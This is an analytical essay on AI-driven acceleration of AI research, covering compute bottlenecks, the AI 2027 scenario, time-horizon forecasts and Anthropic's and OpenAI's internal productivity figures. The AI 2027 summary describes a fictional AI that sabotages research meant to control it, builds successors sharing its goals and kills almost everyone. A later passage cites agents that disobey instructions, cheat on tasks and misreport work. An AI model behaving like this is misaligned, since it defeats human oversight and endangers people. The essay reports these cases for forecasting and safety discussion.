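Davidson had argued against the bottleneck a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics then relied on estimates from other industries, such as a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would cap AI research at five or six times its present pace. Davidson thinks any cap below ten times is implausible, because unlimited labour could design better experiments, stop the failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. The economic estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer, and they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by orders of magnitude.

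The most important reply is that researchers already test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. If AI researchers learn to do this with ever smaller models, they will get more useful results from the same chips. Davidson adds that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's stock of compute, yet algorithms kept improving.

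But some improvements help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who put progress in pretraining algorithms at about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Small experiments might therefore miss some of the best ideas. And since compute grew throughout Davidson's ten years, that record is weaker evidence about a period when the chips stay fixed. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues work through, training compute sets a maximum capability that better algorithms cannot raise.

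Better software can also reduce the compute an experiment needs. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1. This reply, too, would remove the bottleneck only if small experiments or experiments on older models remain informative. The same efficiency gain also makes the frontier model more capable, and if useful experiments have to match its capability, their number does not rise.

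Finally, developers can improve a model after its main training run, with better tools or further training. Davidson expects them to favour whichever route to progress needs the least compute, so compute would limit the speed-up only if it were a bottleneck on every route.

Davidson's best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1. At those values, as the table shows, a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies output by 6 to 10, so compute would limit the speed-up little at first and a great deal later. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute (actual compute times software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. That would be five years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

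### An experiment that could decide it

More data on past spending are unlikely to show whether compute limits the speed-up, because compute, wages and model sizes all rose together. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomizing labour as well.

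A simple version would compare ordinary teams with teams that have twice the labour, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the labour alone brings most of the gain from doubling both, compute is not much of a limit. If it brings almost none of the gain, the sceptics are right, at least at that scale. The developer would then have to try the teams' discoveries in a large training run. Without this step, the experiment could not distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two models, which differ in whether they assume small experiments are enough.

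Ho and Whitfill point out that few organisations could do this, because testing at the frontier takes a frontier developer's compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest saving money by using AI labour in place of human labour. This would also make it possible to test increases in labour much larger than a doubling, which matters because an explosion might multiply labour a hundredfold or more. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would be quick, but managers have no experience of a hundredfold increase in labour.

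Until someone runs such a test, reasonable people can hold a wide range of views. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The length of a training run

Even with abundant compute, time would still be a constraint. A frontier training run can take three months or more, so if every generation of AI needs a new run, about four generations can fit in a year.

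Three years of progress at the recent rate amount to a thousandfold gain in effective compute. Each generation would have to improve on the last by a factor of 5.6 to fit that gain into four generations. Ten years of progress would require a factor of more than 300 per generation. Three-month runs are compatible with the modest version of an explosion, but they make the extreme version much harder. Developers could trade some of their efficiency gains for shorter runs, as Eth and Davidson suggest, or keep improving one model after its main run. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

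Some research steps must also be done one after another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the related problem that a project needs a way to coordinate many agents before it can use them all. Coordination methods have historically kept up with the supply of researchers, but they might not if automation suddenly increases that supply.

### Data where results are hard to check

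Developers may also run short of training data. In mathematics and programming, they can have a model make a huge number of attempts and train it on those that pass an automatic check. In many other fields, progress has relied on internet data and demonstrations by experts. Chan and colleagues warn that after 2028, new internet data will probably arrive too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress.

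In AI research, an agent can quickly see whether a change makes training more efficient, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads or does not exist yet. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to gather enough recordings, and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such obstacles to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

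Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for frontier developers, says that this work depends on scarce experts and that rushing it produces "slop". He sells these environments, but he also knows better than most people how they are made.

Davidson answers that people learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, so a much more efficient way of learning must exist, and automated researchers might find it quickly. Reed doubts they would, because inventing a new approach to AI is probably the kind of work they will be weakest at.

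A shortage of data would not necessarily stop the feedback loop, which requires only the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI advances rapidly in software and mathematics but lags in fields where answers are harder to check. The loop is at risk only if AI research depends on judgement that training on easily checked answers does not produce.

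### Agents on open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

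For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, time on rented chips and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other scored 1, a "strong reject".

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they gave up on promising ones after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

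Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data, so a larger budget would probably not have saved the papers. Davidson's argument that labour can replace compute depends on researchers choosing their experiments well, which these agents failed to do.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-table task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent did find real-world data but otherwise showed most of the same weaknesses, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

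Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews so others can check their interpretation. A harder problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier development needs open-ended research. If most of it is raising measurable scores, which agents already do well, the failures matter less.

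Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 are no longer the newest models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5, although Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a different test, in which two newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed five papers by autonomous agents. They gave average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, and neither clearly recommended any paper for the main track of a conference. They rated correctness high and novelty much lower. This resembles the earlier result, but AI models did the grading and the tasks were different, so it doesn't show whether a newer agent would pass the test that Opus 4.8 failed.

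## The AI 2027 scenario and the forecasts that followed

Growth models and spending records don't settle whether automated research would speed up, and they give no date for the automation itself. The best-known dates come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a footnoted story that describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research and reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027. It defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts several times since.

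### From coding assistant to superintelligence

OpenBrain decides in 2025 to focus on AI that helps with AI research, and each model then helps build the next. The table shows how much faster algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone.

| Date in the scenario | System | Algorithmic progress | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times as fast | Solves well-specified coding problems but gets lost in long tasks |
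| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Almost matches the best human research engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Codes better than any human, quickly and cheaply |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 times | Dominates AI research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Does AI research better than any human |

In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, because coding is no longer the main limit on research. The overall pace of progress roughly doubles, since Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past progress to algorithms and half to compute.

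The rise from 4 to 50 in the next six months depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing what to study and which experiments to run. Agent-2 has the taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist. Once coding takes almost no effort, OpenBrain builds practice tasks in which a thousand copies of a model share some chips and are scored on their research progress. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research questions lacked this kind of taste. But the AI Futures Project cites newer, preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

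### The race and the slowdown

In AI 2027, China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027, which leaves China's leading company only a few months behind OpenBrain. Later that year, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. An employee resigns and leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to carry on, and the scenario gives a separate ending for each outcome.

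Eli Lifland, a co-author, summarizes both endings in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). If the committee votes to race, the AI builds its successors to share its goals, spreads through government and the economy, and directs a boom in robot factories. The United States and China make a deal to end their rivalry, but both countries' AI systems are working against them. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

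If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI. The switch happens to work, and the American AI ends up on the humans' side. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write an ending with a much longer slowdown, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. The authors thought the race more likely, based on their judgement about how governments and companies behave. The scenario contains no separate evidence for that judgement.

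### What rests on data

The figures for chips and data centres are the best supported. The team forecast them early from trends in production and copied them into the story, where they were easy to adjust. The benchmark scores for 2025 and 2026 also extend existing trends.

The date of superintelligence had a weaker basis. Lifland says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, partly because AI seemed good at almost everything except long tasks. By publication, that median had moved later. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely and that their medians were somewhat later. The team produced the accompanying quantitative forecasts of timing and takeoff late in the work. Lifland told AXRP that the team used these forecasts to adjust the spacing of the milestones, but mainly to explain its reasoning,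 because moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much rewriting.

The speed-ups are also judgements. A footnote describes the fourfold figure for Agent-3 as an "uncertain best guess". The team picked one of several possibilities for the goals that the AI develops, and Lifland recalls giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A reader can therefore reject many of the details without rejecting the general course of events, which the team considered likely.

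### The time horizon

Most later forecasts start from a trend in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR put together 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people between a few seconds and many hours. Skilled people attempted them under timed conditions, which gave METR an estimate of the human time for each task. METR then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results, which one can write as:

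p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. METR found that models reached 80% reliability only on tasks about a fifth as long as their time horizon, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. With that value of b, a model with a one-hour horizon completes about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

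Between 2019 and early 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Newer models improved faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Chan and colleagues use about three months for the period since 2024.

By February 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. That month it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, but the range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test.

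If an AI system needs a horizon of 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, to carry out a research project, the horizon would have to double 6.1 times from 14.5 hours.

| Doubling time | Date of a 1,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 months | September 2029 |
| 4 months | Early 2028 |
| 3 months | August 2027 |

The starting point matters almost as much. With a doubling time of four months, starting from the two ends of METR's range gives April 2027 and August 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the three-month trend to projects of several months by mid-2028. That is later than the table implies, so their date leaves some room for a slower trend.

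Horizons also depend on the kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, they look around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's. At a doubling time of four months, horizons take about 17 months to grow 20-fold. Nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace a company's engineers.

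### Criticism of the timeline model

The model that accompanied AI 2027 assigned much of its probability to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon takes about 10% less time than the last. One reason to expect something like this is that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, so the later doublings may be easier.

Under this assumption, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Even a model that could only do one-second tasks at the start would have an infinite horizon by then, so the starting horizon hardly matters. A physicist who writes as titotal focused on this problem in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), and argued that the team had little evidence for such a curve. The physicist also found that a graph the team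 had shared did not match the team's own model.

The team accepted the second point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared METR's measurements with both curves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph.

Some of the disagreement was there from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted.

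In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its original model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates coding, research taste, experiments and compute together. Its first milestone, the automated coder, is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The new model has the same weakness as the old one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that changing one of the new model's 33 parameters, the one for whether doublings get easier, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts almost complete automation of AI research around 2032. The simpler model is easier to check, but it still depends on how one extends a short trend.

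In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

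His estimate of the current uplift lies between the 1.04 to 1.2 found by a METR study, which is probably an underestimate, and the average of 4 reported by Anthropic's employees. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

The group also tried a third method, based on the revenue of AI companies, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. I would not read much into the agreement, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They concede they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results.

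### How the predictions compared with events

The AI 2027 scenario is specific enough to check as time passes. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated that quantitative progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data they raised this to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

- On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, they had predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
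- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. A valuation of $500 billion came in October 2025 instead of June.
- Compute mostly grew as expected, with the possible exception of the largest training run.
- The speed-up of research from AI was far behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it had been at the start.

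The last of these matters most for an intelligence explosion, and an average that includes revenue and data centres partly hides it.

The scenario's heading for early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well, but its chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did not. The AI Futures Project saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, although the predicted gap of about six months between Chinese and American models was close to the seven months it measured. It also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security the scenario gives OpenBrain. The scenario's largest error was its prediction of how prominent AI would be among public concerns.

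### The forecast of November 2026

The forecasts moved later, then earlier. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo's had moved to mid-2028. Some news reports had treated the previous changes as a retreat, but *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes them as gradual.

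A much larger change followed in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. A rougher conversion, which assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms, puts the lead nearer two months. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

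All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is roughly the point when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up. Few histories do, so this result depends on a small share of simulations from a model whose prediction had just proved wrong. The team looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that their post, written in haste, might contain mistakes.

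Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reached a similar view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds is the same open question as whether r is above 1. A single measured speed-up shows that automation helps, but not how much the next improvement will help.

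Outsiders also cannot check the measurement itself well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For its forecast dates, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. It wants developers to slow down, so it does not offer 2027 as a prediction of what will happen if governments or companies take its advice.

### Other dated forecasts

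Company leaders expect something similar, a little later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He means a system that, when told to, would make a better version of itself without help. Axios calls Anthropic's announcements on the subject partly "a positioning play", since the company has built its brand on being the responsible developer. In October 2025 OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it has commercial reasons to make that target ambitious.

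Anthropic had earlier predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this a chance of around 6%, using its own definition of the term. The forecasts concern different achievements, so their dates cannot simply be averaged. For example, an AI system could complete a research project lasting several months and still need people to decide which project was worth doing.

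Researchers outside these groups are more divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen. The academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers, who know more about current systems but whose employers profit from high expectations.

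*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an older and much larger survey, conducted in 2023, of 2,778 researchers from across the field. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and, within five years, makes technological progress more than ten times as fast. A majority of those who answered gave this argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct, and the 2016 results were similar. The survey took place before AI wrote most of the code at frontier developers, and the question concerned a slower and broader acceleration than the one in AI 2027.

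### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for a slow transition. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions kept control of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. A hospital has to wait for developers to turn a better model into a reliable product, and then needs time to change how it works. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power because owners first had to redesign buildings and production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

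They also doubt that better methods will translate directly into ability. Benchmarks measure what is easy to measure, so a high score on a bar exam is weak evidence that an AI can do a lawyer's daily work. Much useful knowledge exists only inside organisations, and AI can acquire it only through real-world use, which safety and cost slow down. Self-driving cars took many years to get from impressive demonstrations to a limited service. On this view, even AI that automates its own research would have to wait for feedback from real-world use.

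Finally, they question how far AI can exceed human ability. In some fields, such as forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, they expect AI to do little better than trained people with good tools. They think more and more of people's work will be specifying tasks and supervising AI.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. They also saw no reason to think human ability is close to the maximum.

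Adoption across the economy matters less for whether an intelligence explosion happens than for its effects. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses its best models inside the company, where no hospital or regulator has to approve them. Slow adoption elsewhere could delay the benefits and some of the dangers without slowing the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The argument about real-world feedback is a stronger objection to the scenario, because it applies to any skill that a developer cannot test on its own computers.

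The two sides later found that they disagreed more about future AI than about current AI. In a joint essay published in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed that AI would be like a normal technology until much more general systems arrived, and that those systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon.

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which measures how dependable AI agents are. Chan and colleagues cite it in their account of how agents disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work. Kapoor also co-wrote the test of open-ended research that agents failed. Both results support the view that agents are better at well-defined tasks than at doing research dependably. But newer models have replaced the ones tested, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that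 agents can speed up research a good deal while people still correct their mistakes.

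## What Anthropic and OpenAI measured in their own research

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first inside frontier developers, whose staff use new models before anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI both published internal figures in 2026. Most of these measure the amount of work done, such as lines of code or completed tasks, and a company can do much more work without its models improving much faster. Both companies also benefit from appearing to move fast. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, Anthropic released its first large set of figures days after filing to go public.

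### More code per engineer

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs itself. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

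Both figures have risen since. Infobae reported in October that Anthropic, in a securities filing, put Claude's share of code at over 90% for September and daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. The new share may not be comparable with the earlier 80%, which leaves out scripts and experimental code. Company leaders were already citing 90% in June, but they included both.

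The jump from 8 to 45 mostly shows that lines of code are a weak measure of productivity. Anthropic's research did not become five times faster in one quarter. In August the company still said that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic concedes that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

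Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long, so they did not save the company four years of work.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March. Their median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the figure is very unlikely to be literally true, since Anthropic would then be just as well off without AI if its technical staff could put in four hours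 of work for every hour they work now, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Someone can write four times as much code while the rest of the job takes as long as before.

### Experiments with a score to beat

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the result must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

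Because the task stays the same, the test is good for comparing one model with another, or with a person. But the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a gain in real training, where engineers have already removed much of the waste.

A second project came closer to research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

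The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so the result is evidence that they can explore a problem without step-by-step instructions. They also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A search that tries many ideas against one score can produce a method that fits the test better than the real problem. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions without a score, the agents wrote poor papers.

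### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested judgement more directly with records of real work from January to March 2026, in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

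Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Since every model faced the same moments, the rise is evidence that newer models choose better. The test includes only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

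The usefulness of such a model depends on how often researchers go wrong, which Anthropic did not report. If a quarter of their decisions were wrong turns, the model would have the better idea about 31% of the time, and the researcher would still need to recognise those cases. The judge knew where the human's choice had led but had to guess how the model's suggestion would have turned out, because nobody tried it.

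Anthropic later published a broader measure, the share of its research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic calculates it from ratings by its own models. If those models began to rate the same work higher, or if staff divided their projects into tasks differently, the share would change even if the research did not. The share also measures the amount of work Claude leads rather than its importance, and the remaining 74% may include most of the decisions that determine whether a project succeeds.

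### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may need. In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

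Several of OpenAI's figures measure how much AI its researchers use, and they count failed runs the same as successful ones. By mid-August, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, rising to $2,400 by October. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

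OpenAI's researchers mostly had the agents write code, give technical help and monitor training runs. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, so the agents cannot account for the whole increase. Attendance also fell at the office hours where teams help researchers with technical faults, and one team stopped holding them. This is more convincing evidence that the agents are helping.

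OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

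The trend is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, in the September report, an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Second, researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they assign harder work as the agents improve, the success rates understate progress, but if they learn which tasks suit agents, the rates overstate it. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, but this figure has a similar weakness because a Claude model judged the results.

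A success rate of 46% doesn't save 46% of the time, because someone has to check the results for failures, and this checking may cancel out much of the gain.

### Amdahl's law

The spread between 79% and 25% matters because research needs all these kinds of work. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

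Here p is the share of the total time that the part originally took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 of them 50 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 1.8, and people still spend 10 hours on the rest, so the project takes 11.8 hours. That is about 8.5 times faster than before, and the human work now makes up 85% of the time.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes 50 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
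|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

Once AI is very fast at some tasks, speeding those tasks up further helps little compared with extending AI to more tasks. A company can therefore see a 52-fold speed-up on one kind of task but only a modest gain overall.

Anthropic has already hit this limit, because its engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. It responded with an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects compute to become a tighter limit.

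Speeding up a task helps most when other work is waiting for it. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

The law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers can change it. If experiments become easy to set up, researchers with enough chips can run more of them and spend less time deciding which one to try. Anthropic argues that this approach suits AI research, where new ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, Claude could speed up progress a great deal without ever learning to choose research directions well.

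### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best evidence against trusting people's impressions comes from a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes the trial, in which 16 experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. This prevented them from using it only where they expected it to help, which would have made AI look more useful than it was.

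The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took about 20% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers used models from early 2025, on code they knew better than any AI did. Their mistaken beliefs about AI's benefits are harder to dismiss, because most later estimates of those benefits also depend on what users believe.

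METR began a second experiment in August 2025. In its raw results, AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The following February, METR (2026) called the data unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could not properly measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier.

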